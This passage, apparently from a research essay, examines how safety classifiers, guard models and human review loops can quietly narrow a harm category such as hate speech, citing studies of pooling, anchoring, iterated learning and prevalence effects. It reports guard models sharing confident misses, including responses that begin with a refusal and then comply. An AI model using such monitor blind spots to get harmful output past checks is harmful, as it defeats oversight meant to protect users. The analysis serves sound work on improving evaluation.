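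The misses were not concentrated enough to remove any topic entirely. However, a topic counts as covered if even one of its posts is found, and topics had about 17 posts on average. Even in a topic with only three posts, if each had an independent 81% chance of being found, the chance of missing all three would be less than 1%. The test would therefore detect the complete loss of a topic but not a serious shortage of its posts.

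Grouping posts into topics by their words also limits what the test can detect. Sarcastic microaggressions might be spread over dozens of topics, and a classifier could miss all of them while still finding other microaggressions in every topic. In the first experiment, the classifier had also trained on a labeled random sample of three quarters of the microaggressions. A team with that many random examples probably wouldn't need a model to learn what its category contains.

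### Who chose the documents in the answer key?

To test recall, someone must first find and list the true members of the category. For the Bush emails, the organizers combined human search and machine learning to choose which emails the assessors would read. An aspect of a topic that neither method found would have had no folder, so missing it could not have lowered any program's score. Critics have suggested that lists made this way favor programs that resemble the methods that produced them.

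The usual way to build such a key is pooling. Several search systems each rank the collection, the organizers merge the top of each list into a pool, and assessors judge the documents in the pool. Anything that every system ranked low stays out and usually counts as irrelevant. If $P$ is the pool, $C$ the category and $M$ the items a model finds, then the measured recall is

$$\frac{|M \cap C \cap P|}{|C \cap P|}$$

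Suppose 80 of the 100 hateful posts are in the pool, and the model finds 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Its measured recall is 87.5%, though its true recall is 70%. Changing the definition to exclude 20 of the missed posts would inflate measured recall by the same amount, but here the definition stays the same.

Cormack and Grossman note that pools are known to be incomplete but still allow stable comparisons between systems. A much smaller pool, which one team built through interactive searching, produced almost the same ranking of systems as the official pool. This makes sense if the missing documents are hard for all the systems, because leaving them out then inflates every system's score about equally. A safety team may be able to rely on a pooled golden set to tell which of two classifiers is better, but the set would be a bad guide to what the category includes.

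Grossman and colleagues checked for this bias in two ways. Their program did about as well on collections that other people had labeled independently, including 800,000 tweets. They also had three new assessors judge a sample of 50 emails per topic. The program's recall was 88% when measured against the assessors' majority vote, and between 70% and 73% when measured against each assessor's own judgments.

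They attribute the lower figures mainly to mistakes by the assessors. If 30% of the emails an assessor calls relevant are not relevant, even a perfect program can appear to have a recall of only 70%. This explanation is plausible, particularly since the figure rises when the three assessors' votes are combined. Emails that the original selection overlooked would also lower the figures. A sample of 50 emails is too small to learn much from about the rarest of ten or so folders.

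### Do the same conditions hold for safety categories?

Cormack and Grossman's simulated reviewer applied a fixed standard, so an email from an unusual part of the topic counted as relevant whenever it came up. A person refining a definition of hate speech, however, might read 300 open slurs before labeling the first coded insult harmless. The classifier would then learn to rank similar posts lower, and the person would be less likely to see another.

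One of Cormack and Grossman's legal cases hints that a search can follow the reviewer's idea of relevance. The final authority considered only 31% of the documents the reviewer accepted to be relevant. For part of the run, Cormack and Grossman's new program did worse than their older one. They suggest it may have been finding documents that the reviewer considered relevant but the authority did not, though they could not examine the documents to check.

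Legal teams also review until they have found nearly every relevant document. *Technology Assisted Reviews* (2018) reports that recall with continuous active learning typically levels off at 80% to 90% after people have reviewed 30% to 40% of a collection, and that finding the last few relevant documents means reviewing almost all of it. The Bush emails were much easier, and the program found 96% of the relevant ones after retrieving twice as many emails as there were relevant ones, plus 1,000.

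Even in favorable cases, the reviewing work grows with the number of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, point out that this limits the method to rare, high-stakes classes, such as legal evidence or security threats. If a platform receives ten million posts a day and one in a thousand is hateful, its reviewers would have to read at least 10,000 posts a day to find them all. Refinement sessions are much shorter. In the Agile Modeling study, each user rated 600 images from a pool of millions. A language model can read far more, but this does not help with posts it misreads.

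The content of the categories probably matters too. People who write to a governor about bottled water tend to mention water and have no reason to avoid the word, while some people who post hate speech choose their words to get past a filter. The simulations are therefore good evidence for a team that searches a fixed archive under a settled policy for something with a recognizable vocabulary, but much weaker evidence for a team that reads a few hundred retrieved posts and rewrites its policy along the way.

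### Shared misses among guard models

Guard models are classifiers that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Reviewing the cases where several guard models disagree works only if the models miss different things. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much their misses overlap. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The paper studied a setup that sends a verdict to a stronger LLM judge only when Jev's confidence is below 93%, which is selection by uncertainty.

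Of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, Jev classified 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence, so the stronger judge would never have received them. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced these confident misses from 11.2% of the harmful responses to 1.9%, but it also increased the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge from about 19% to 63%.

Llama-Guard-3, an open guard model, confidently missed 10.9% of the 267 harmful responses. If its misses were unrelated to Jev's, it should have missed about three of the 30 responses that Jev confidently missed, but it missed 15. WildGuard, another open model, missed 16 of the 30, compared with about four expected if its misses were unrelated to Jev's. Comparing Jev with Llama-Guard-3 would therefore expose at most half of Jev's confident misses. Comparing all three models would still leave between one and 15 of the 30 undetected.

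More capable models did not help much in a second, smaller test. Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model using Jev's scores as a reward, and two people labeled 200 of its responses from the end of training. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which small, fast LLM judges repeated more than 85% of the most confident errors of models like Jev.

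Disagreement did expose one possible blind spot. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard's scores as the reward instead, WildGuard confidently passed more responses that gpt-oss-120b, one of their two reference models, labeled harmful. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. The other reference model, Qwen3Guard, labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team relying on it alone would have missed the pattern. No human checked these responses, and gpt-oss-120b may have been too strict.

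About 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard passed seem to have been harmful. How serious that rate is depends on how common the category is. Facebook reported a hate speech prevalence of about 0.1% in 2020, and in a category that rare, a similar rate of shared misses would mean that the models were missing nearly all of its members.

It is also uncertain how many of these were really misses. The two people who labeled the 200 responses often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.21. None of the ten confident misses was labeled harmful by both of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' shared blind spot seems to lie on a boundary that people also find unclear. The 30 misses in the larger test came from different responses, with different human labels, and may include clearer violations.

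If the shared misses are mostly borderline cases, losing them is less serious than losing insults that any expert would recognize. But a team revising a definition most needs to read borderline cases, and selecting by high scores, uncertainty or disagreement will not show it the ones that every model confidently passes.

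## How could a narrow view of cases narrow the category itself?

A reviewer who never sees a coded insult can still think that coded insults are hate speech. The category narrows only if people also revise it to fit the cases they did see. One round of a refinement loop looks like this:

$$D_t \rightarrow M_t \rightarrow L_t \rightarrow D_{t+1}$$

In round $t$, a model applies the written definition $D_t$ and retrieves the items $M_t$. Reviewers give those items the labels $L_t$, and the team uses the labels to write the next definition, $D_{t+1}$. An item outside $M_t$ gets no label, so it can influence the new definition only if the old text already covers it or someone on the team brings up similar cases from memory.

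Reviewers can discover that a retrieved item doesn't belong in a category, but they can't discover that an item belongs if they never see it. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* (Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, 2020) makes this point about recommender systems and compares it to confirmation bias, people's habit of looking for evidence that they are right. In a refinement loop, reviewers may not notice that a definition is too narrow, whereas a definition that is too broad produces false alarms they have to deal with.

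### An invented example

This example uses invented figures. A platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are violations under the intended category. Of those, 600 are open, with slurs or explicit threats, and 400 use coded language. The model retrieves 95% of the open violations and 5% of the coded ones. Reviewers therefore see 570 open violations and 20 coded ones, and the model's recall is 59%.

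Coded messages make up 40% of the violations but only about 3% of the violations that reviewers see. Someone who reads 30 of those 590 violations will see one coded message on average, and has about a one in three chance of seeing none. The reviewers don't know that there are 400 coded messages, because they have only 20. Those 20 are mixed in with harmless messages the model retrieved by mistake, and may look more like those mistakes than like the open violations.

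Suppose the team treats the 20 as borderline and rewrites the definition around slurs and explicit threats, which reviewers find easy to apply consistently. The category now has 600 members in this stream. The model finds 570 of them, so its recall is 95%. But the platform now catches only 57% of the original 1,000 violations, slightly fewer than before.

Now suppose someone on the team recognizes the code. The team adds it to the definition, with the 20 messages as examples, and retrains the model. The model then retrieves 240 of the coded violations (60%) and the 570 open ones, for a total of 810 out of 1,000, or 81% recall.

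| | Violations under the current definition | Found by the model | Reported recall | Share of the original 1,000 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retrieval | 1,000 | 590 | 59% | 59% |
| Definition rewritten around open markers | 600 | 570 | 95% | 57% |
| Coded language added | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 81% |

The team that narrowed its definition reports the higher recall, even though it catches 240 fewer violations.

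Both teams started from the same 590 messages, so their outcomes differed because of how reviewers handled the 20 coded messages, not because of the model's selection. We can't tell from the arithmetic which outcome is more likely in practice, but it could depend on ordinary details such as how the queue is divided. If ten reviewers split it, each sees about two coded messages and may never learn that the others saw some too. A single reviewer who sees all 20 together can spot the pattern much more easily.

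The decision also affects what reviewers see in the next round. If the narrowing team retrains its model with the 20 messages labeled as harmless, and retrieval of coded violations falls from 5% to 1%, its reviewers will see only four coded violations. The other team's 240 coded messages may well include codes that nobody had recognized.

### A simulated reviewer with a fixed standard

Sun and colleagues simulated a loop in which the user always labels items correctly, which separates the effect of selection from any change in the user's judgment. They represented relevant and irrelevant items as two clouds of 1,000 points each. In each of 200 rounds, an algorithm chose an item, the simulated user labeled it, and the algorithm updated its classifier. They ran the simulation 40 times.

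When the algorithm chose items at random, or chose the ones it was least certain about, its boundary converged on the true one. When it favored items it already rated as relevant, it classified fewer and fewer points as relevant. This is probably because its new examples came mostly from the relevant points farthest from the boundary, which made the relevant region look smaller than it was. More labeling made the problem worse, as the boundary moved further when the user labeled every item than when they labeled half.

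By the end, the classifier gave 4% of the relevant items a probability below 0.5, so a user relying on it would be unlikely to see them. In a similar simulation with real movie ratings, the figure was 75%. That classifier used only the movies' genres, which are a poor guide to whether someone will like a film.

Continuous active learning also favors high-scoring items, but it does well in legal searches. Unlike the simulated filter, these searches add random documents in every round and continue until reviewers have found nearly everything.

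In the simulation, the classifier's boundary narrowed, but the category itself did not, because the simulated user's idea of relevance stayed the same throughout. For the category to narrow as well, people would have to adopt the classifier's boundary as their own, for example by writing a definition that describes the cases the model keeps showing them.

### Iterated learning

Could many small revisions change a category in a way that nobody would have accepted in one step? Psychologists and linguists study a related process called iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned the same way. Language is the usual example, since children learn to speak from parents who learned from their own parents.

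Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed a chain of idealized learners. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every hypothesis before any evidence. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule using data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis is its prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw.

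Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, illustrate this with Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages. A Quenya speaker spends a year teaching it to an English speaker, who then teaches it to another English speaker, and so on. If the learners fit the assumptions of the paper's theorem, they will eventually teach each other English instead of Quenya.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the previous learner's hypothesis $h'$ already follows the prior. The probability that the next learner picks hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $d$ is then

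$$\sum_d P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

A chain that reaches the prior stays there. It moves toward the prior because the prior affects every learner's conclusion, while the first learner's data enters the chain only once.

In an invented example, suppose each learner adopts either a broad definition of hate speech, which includes coded insults, or a narrow one, which doesn't. Every learner starts by assigning 80% probability to the narrow definition and 20% to the broad one. Each then sees a single coded insult labeled by the previous person, who applies their own definition but makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the original teacher holds the broad definition, the first learner has a 63% chance of adopting it. The chance falls to 43% for the second learner and 32% for the third, and by the tenth it is about 20%, the same as the starting probability.

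The result assumes that all the learners have the same prior, that each sees only the previous learner's data, and that they pick hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead, the outcome depends on the amount of data as well as on the prior. In the example, such learners would follow the one label they saw, and in the long run half of them would hold the broad definition. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, summarizes the field's view that chains move toward systems that reflect learners' biases but match the prior exactly only in restricted cases.

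The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other. Griffiths and Kalish describe "sinks", states that a chain can enter but not leave, and a refinement loop could have one. In their model, a new learner who sees no coded insults relies on the prior, and so might still choose the broad definition. A policy team, however, keeps its current definition from one round to the next. If the narrow definition stops the model from retrieving coded insults, nothing in the loop gives the team a reason to broaden it again, even if every member would have preferred the broad definition at the start.

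### Chains of people and chains of language models

People in experiments often behave much as the theorem predicts. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) showed people cartoon amoebae whose nuclei varied in shape, color and size. There were eight possible amoebae, and each "species" contained four of them. Participants saw two members of a species and chose among the 15 categories that fit. A computer then drew two new examples at random from the chosen category for the next round, and the experiment ran for ten rounds.

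Some chains started with a simple rule such as "round nucleus", and others with a rule plus an exception or a species whose members had little in common. Most chains ended at a rule based on a single feature, wherever they started, usually within two or three rounds. In a second experiment, participants saw three examples each time, which left only five categories to choose from. These chains also moved toward single-feature rules, but more slowly, and had not settled after ten rounds. The researchers excluded people who seemed to be answering at random, including 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment.

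"Contains a slur" is also a rule based on a single feature, and "contains a slur, or uses one of these codes" is a rule with exceptions. The experiments suggest that the more complicated version will last longer if each round passes on more examples. But the participants had no reason to care which amoebae belonged together, whereas a policy team knows why it wants to remove hate speech, and that purpose can keep a complicated category stable. A policy team can also look up its old decisions, while the participants probably didn't realize that their own answers were coming back to them, because the experimenters mixed several chains together.

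Language models can show the same pattern. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran GPT-4 in 100 chains of 12 steps on each of several tasks. In one, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with that bias and showed GPT-4 the results for its next estimate. The chains started with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. By the end, most estimates were close to 0% or 100%, much like those of people in earlier studies. GPT-4 was not retrained, so the drift came entirely from how it interpreted each new set of flips.

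This suggests that a language model in a refinement loop, repeatedly asked to restate a definition from a few examples, might drift toward its own default reading of "hate speech". However, the study did not test GPT-4 on defining categories, and the theorem applies only to models that sample their answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) again uses the task of estimating proportions, this time to distinguish models that sample from models that decide deterministically.

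Repeated processing can increase or reduce variety. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rephrase a text, or translate it into another language and back. Some texts settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones for as long as the experiment ran. The change in diversity depended partly on the starting sentence and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

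### When people and models take turns

In a refinement loop, the people and the model have different biases, which violates the assumption of a common prior. One might hope the category would settle on an average of their biases.

*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of a chain of learners who judged how often sentences in an artificial language followed a grammatical rule. Half of the learners strongly expected the rule to hold in about 9% of sentences, and the other half weakly expected it to hold in about 67%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27%. Learners with weak expectations adjusted much more to the evidence they received from the others than learners with strong expectations did. Smith lists the effect of such differences between learners as an open question.

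If this carries over, the category will end up closer to the interpretation that changes less easily, whether that is the model's or the reviewers'. A language model might keep treating "hate speech" as "slurs" whatever examples its prompt contains, while the reviewers revise their criteria each round. The category would then drift toward the model's interpretation. But if a team retrains a small classifier on its own labels, and its reviewer is a specialist who has studied coded insults for years, the classifier will change more easily than the specialist, and the loop could pull it toward the specialist's interpretation. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect drift toward detectability, but it suggests that teams should worry about it when their model is harder to change than their reviewers' criteria.

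Navarro and colleagues also simulated a jury in which each juror sees the previous juror's vote. On the trial evidence alone, each juror was 60% inclined to favor the plaintiff. But they treated the previous vote as new information, although everyone had heard the same evidence. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff had risen to 67%. Something similar could happen if a reviewer labels a few coded messages harmless, retrains the model on those labels, and then treats the model's matching predictions as independent confirmation, when they only reflect the reviewer's own opinion.

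### Cases from outside the loop

The theorem's conclusion also fails if learners receive evidence from outside the chain. In the example with the broad and narrow definitions, suppose every learner sees one more coded insult, labeled by an outside expert who holds the broad definition and also makes mistakes 10% of the time. In the long run, 57% of learners will adopt the broad definition, up from 20%. With three such labels per learner, the figure is 93%. The learners' priors are unchanged, but they no longer determine the result alone, because the expert's evidence also enters the chain at every step.

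A refinement loop often has evidence from outside the model. Real users write the messages, and the model only selects them. User complaints can reveal violations that the model missed. A golden set that experts labeled before the loop began is a fixed reference, as long as the team doesn't relabel it to match each new definition.

Outside evidence helps only if it includes the cases at risk of being dropped from the category. A golden set drawn from the 590 violations in the earlier example would contain hardly any coded language. Sun and colleagues' model allows some randomly chosen items to be mixed with the filtered ones, but coded violations are so rare that a random sample would include very few.

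Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain can also preserve its starting hypothesis without outside help if each learner gets slightly more examples than the one before. The number only has to grow with the logarithm of the learner's position, so each doubling of the chain's length adds the same number of examples. But those examples must be a fair sample of what the previous learner believes. A model that retrieves 95% of open violations and 5% of coded ones doesn't provide a fair sample, however many messages reviewers read.

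A related result comes from language models trained on their own output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the open models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. In each generation, they retrained the original model on text written by the previous generation's model. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. The link between sentence structure and meaning became more systematic for about three generations, then weakened.

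Guo and colleagues then tried keeping only 70% of the text in each generation. The systematic structure did not survive when they chose the 70% at random, but it did when they kept the 70% that scored best on separate tests of usefulness, such as whether a reader could answer questions from the passage. The model that wrote the text had no part in the scoring. For a hate speech policy, the closest equivalent might be a check based on the policy's purpose, such as asking the people whom messages target whether the current definition still covers what harms them. The comparison is loose because no person labeled anything in these chains.

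### Writing from the last definition or from the full record

When a team revises a definition, it may work only from the current text and the latest batch of cases. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how much information is lost this way. Language-model agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and wrote a note of up to 300 characters for the next, which started from that note alone. After eight agents, the chain did about as well as a single agent with full memory after about four games.

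The notes preserved most of what earlier agents had worked out but gained new facts slowly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the facts stated correctly in one note were still correct in the next, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. Liu attributes this to some rules becoming apparent only after several games. An agent that sees one puzzling event doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out of the note, so later agents can't connect it with similar events.

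Liu then let each writer read the record of all earlier games but kept the 300-character limit. On the ten games where each model had lost the most, the change recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out or still open made little difference. Longer notes helped, apparently because they had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

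Coded language may pose the same problem for human reviewers. If the 20 coded messages arrive over ten rounds, each batch contains about two, and a team that looks only at the latest batch might dismiss them as oddities every time. A team that keeps every odd case and rereads the whole file before each revision is more likely to notice that the 20 belong together. However, Liu's games had fixed rules to check a note against, while a team's idea of hate speech may change for good reasons between readings. The file would also still be missing the 380 coded messages that the model didn't retrieve.

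## Does working with a model change how reviewers judge the same case?

A reviewer reads a comment that compares immigrants to vermin and isn't sure whether the policy covers it. If the screen shows that the model scored the comment as harmless, the reviewer may judge it harmless too. If the last 50 posts all contained open slurs, the comment may seem mild by comparison. The model retrieved the comment in both cases, so better retrieval would not solve either problem.

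### Anchoring on the model's label

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured it. Crowd workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and several could apply to one excerpt. Five people labeled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

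One group worked without help. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's suggested labels below each excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth group got a form with GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted. The researchers also ran versions with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and with conversations from Boston. In total, 410 people made over 7,000 annotations.

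Without help, majorities chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Majorities who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, and knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. If the assisted groups kept every suggestion they would have chosen anyway, they accepted between two thirds and four fifths of the suggestions that an unassisted majority did not choose.

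Annotators also agreed with each other more often. All five chose the same suggested label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it. A team that treats agreement as a sign of reliable labels would therefore have trusted the labels most in the condition that steered annotators most strongly.

People spent between 66 and 79 seconds on an excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no worse on questions that checked basic understanding, so they were probably still paying attention.

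Schroeder and colleagues then used each group's labels as an answer key for GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, though neither model's labels had changed. The two models also agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with unassisted people, so checking one against the other would also have made them look more accurate.

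At least one category became wider. Majorities of unassisted reviewers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while majorities of reviewers who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. Someone studying why people got vaccinated would have seen this go from the rarest personal motivation to one of the most common. GPT-4 seems to have used the label more broadly than people did, and people adopted its usage. If a model labeled coded insults as harmless, the same tendency would make the category of insults narrower.

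However, the experiment gives less direct evidence about narrowing. Drift toward detectability would come from labels GPT-4 left out, but the overlap figures count the labels it suggested. The high F1 score is some evidence that people rarely added labels of their own, because each one would have counted as a miss for GPT-4.

It's also unclear whether the assisted labels were worse. With 20 labels to remember, people working alone may have overlooked some that GPT-4 was right to suggest. Crowd workers also have little reason to defend their own reading of an unfamiliar codebook. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might anchor less on the suggestions, which matters because refinement loops often rely on policy experts.

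### Learning a model's bias

A model's verdicts can also influence how people judge later cases, including ones for which they haven't seen a verdict. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people judged 53% of all the sets to be more sad.

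The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets as more sad. To find out why the bias had grown, they retrained it twice on artificial labels with the same three-point bias. The classifier reproduced the bias without increasing it when the labels were otherwise correct, but it labeled every set as more sad when they were otherwise random, probably because the bias was the only pattern left to learn. A team that labels its borderline cases inconsistently might likewise end up with a classifier that exaggerates a slight bias in those labels.

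Next, 50 new people did the task with the classifier trained on human answers. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. When the classifier's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's, also changed over time. Before they worked with the classifier, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the last of six blocks of trials, they called 61.4% sad, which is about three quarters of the way to the classifier's 65%.

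People who saw another person's answers instead of the classifier's did not drift in this way. They changed only 11% of the answers their partner disagreed with, and their first answers stayed about the same. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the human partners were less biased than the classifier and called only about 55% of the sets sad.

Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions of the experiment in which they misled people about the source of the answers. One group saw the classifier's answers but thought they came from a person. In the last block, this group called 55.3% of the sets sad. The other group saw human answers but thought they came from an AI, and called 54.6% of the sets sad. Both groups had drifted, but less than the people who knowingly worked with the classifier. The bias in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI both seem to have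 contributed to the drift.

The same process can improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. When they worked with one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by about two points. In follow-up studies, where people worked with a single algorithm for longer, both effects were larger.

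Reviewers might therefore learn to recognize a coded insult from a model that detects it, which would be a benefit of the refinement loop. But a team couldn't rely on its reviewers' impressions to tell whether they were learning the right thing. People in the dot experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally.

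The last experiment is closest to reading retrieved cases, because people saw examples without verdicts. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces that differed in race and gender. They picked a white man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated images and in 38% afterward. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

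This effect was modest, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of their effects last. Still, it suggests that a one-sided set of examples can change what people consider typical of a category.

### Labeling before seeing the verdict

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has given one. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow* does this for teams that use an LLM judge to grade an AI assistant's answers from 1 to 5. The standard view hides the judge's grades and reasoning while a person grades the answers and explains each grade. The full view then shows both sets of grades, so the person can see where they differ. For each answer, the tool calculates

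$$\text{alignment} = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{|\text{AI grade} - \text{human grade}|}{4}\right)$$

If a reviewer gave an answer a 2 and the judge gave it a 4, alignment would be 50%. If the reviewer had seen the judge's grade and settled on 3, alignment would rise to 75%, although the rubric would be no better. Hiding the judge's grades from reviewers prevents this in the first round. An AI then rewrites the rubric to improve alignment, and the team grades again.

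Microsoft recommends reusing the same test cases in each round to track progress, and trying fresh cases after several rounds. So from the second round on, reviewers grade answers to questions for which they may have already read the judge's reasoning. The standard view hides the judge's new grades, but reviewers may remember its earlier ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before seeing the model's answer in every trial, and their answers still drifted.

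*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a similar safeguard at Meta. An LLM judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. Otherwise, a more senior reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Auditors check a sample of these decisions.

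The combined workflow was more accurate than people or the model judge alone. In deciding whether one business agent had completed the customer's task, people were 68% accurate, the judge 76%, and the two together 82%. For another agent, people and the judge were each 75% accurate, and the two together were 82% accurate. These figures are observational and have no confidence intervals, so they don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the first label independent.

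Independence seems particularly valuable because the judges could be poor. Luo and Gao scored them by subtracting the share of non-problems they wrongly flagged from the share of real problems they caught, so 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 is perfect. The judges had been in use for over a year when auditors first measured how well they detected failures caused by the agent's own limitations. They scored −0.02, so a reviewer who anchored on their verdicts would have been relying on noise. The score later rose to 0.55.

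The model can still influence the category in two ways under this workflow. If the judge and the first reviewer both miss a violation, the label becomes final without a second review, unless the case falls into an audit sample. The senior reviewer, who settles disputes, also sees the judge's reasoning. Those disputes can lead to changes in the guidelines, so anchoring could return at the stage where it most affects the written definition.

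The people and the judges also shared guidelines and reference labels, and both improved over four and a half months. Later, the human labels matched the auditors' labels completely. Luo and Gao say this made human accuracy impossible to measure, rather than perfect. When auditors and reviewers have worked together for a long time, perfect agreement may mean that the audit is no longer independent.

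### Is unaided grading reliable enough?

Hiding the model's answer only helps if people can judge the case well by themselves. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire agrees that showing the verdict first tends to lead to rubber-stamping. She cites research by Agudo and colleagues in which people usually went along with a system's assessment even when it was wrong. But she argues that people who grade first have to reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to one number without any support. Two graders may interpret the rubric differently or overlook different details, and criteria drift adds to the problem.

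Her objection fits Schroeder and colleagues' results, because their unassisted annotators had low to medium agreement on many labels. A label made without the model's influence may therefore still be a poor record of what the category is meant to cover. But poor agreement alone isn't a reason to show reviewers the model's verdict first. Anchoring on that verdict would make their labels agree more without making them more accurate, unless the model is right more often than the reviewers.

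Dietz suggests a different division of work, in which experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request and a language model searches the answers for them. For a medical question, an expert might specify that a good answer mentions a drug's interaction with alcohol. The model then only has to find that statement, and the expert doesn't have to give the whole answer a single grade.

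Something similar could work for hate speech. Before seeing a verdict, reviewers could record whether a post targets a group, whether it quotes someone else and whether it uses a known code. These answers are easier to compare than a single label, and if the labels later changed, the answers would show which part of the definition had shifted. But even if an expert specifies "demeans people for their religion", a model doing the searching may still miss posts that do so in coded language.

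### When members of the category become rare

A model also affects how common violations are among the posts a reviewer reads, which can change the reviewer's judgments even if they never see a verdict. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end. For some participants, that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they hadn't before. Participants who kept seeing the same mix did not change their standard.

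This widening happened even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, or added payment for consistency to that instruction. It also happened with more complex categories. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more ambiguous proposals.

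In one version of their experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and people then called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. That version resembles a queue of high-scoring posts, in which violations are far more common than on the platform as a whole.

Research on visual search had long found the opposite pattern, known as the low-prevalence effect. For example, people looking for weapons in simulated airport X-rays missed a much higher proportion of them when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that feedback could explain the difference. They analyzed 51 people who judged blue and purple dots, with and without being told whether each answer was correct. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called fewer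 dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it.

The proposed explanation is that reviewers notice different things with feedback than without it. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts. If 50 of 100 posts are violations, the reviewer makes ten errors of each kind. If only ten are violations, the reviewer makes two misses and 18 false alarms. With feedback, the reviewer learns that nearly all the errors are false alarms and flags fewer posts. Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that they are flagging 26 posts instead of 50, and may start flagging more to compensate.

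### Skin lesions and blood cells

Later studies used harder, more realistic images. They measured how strict people were with a number called the criterion:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

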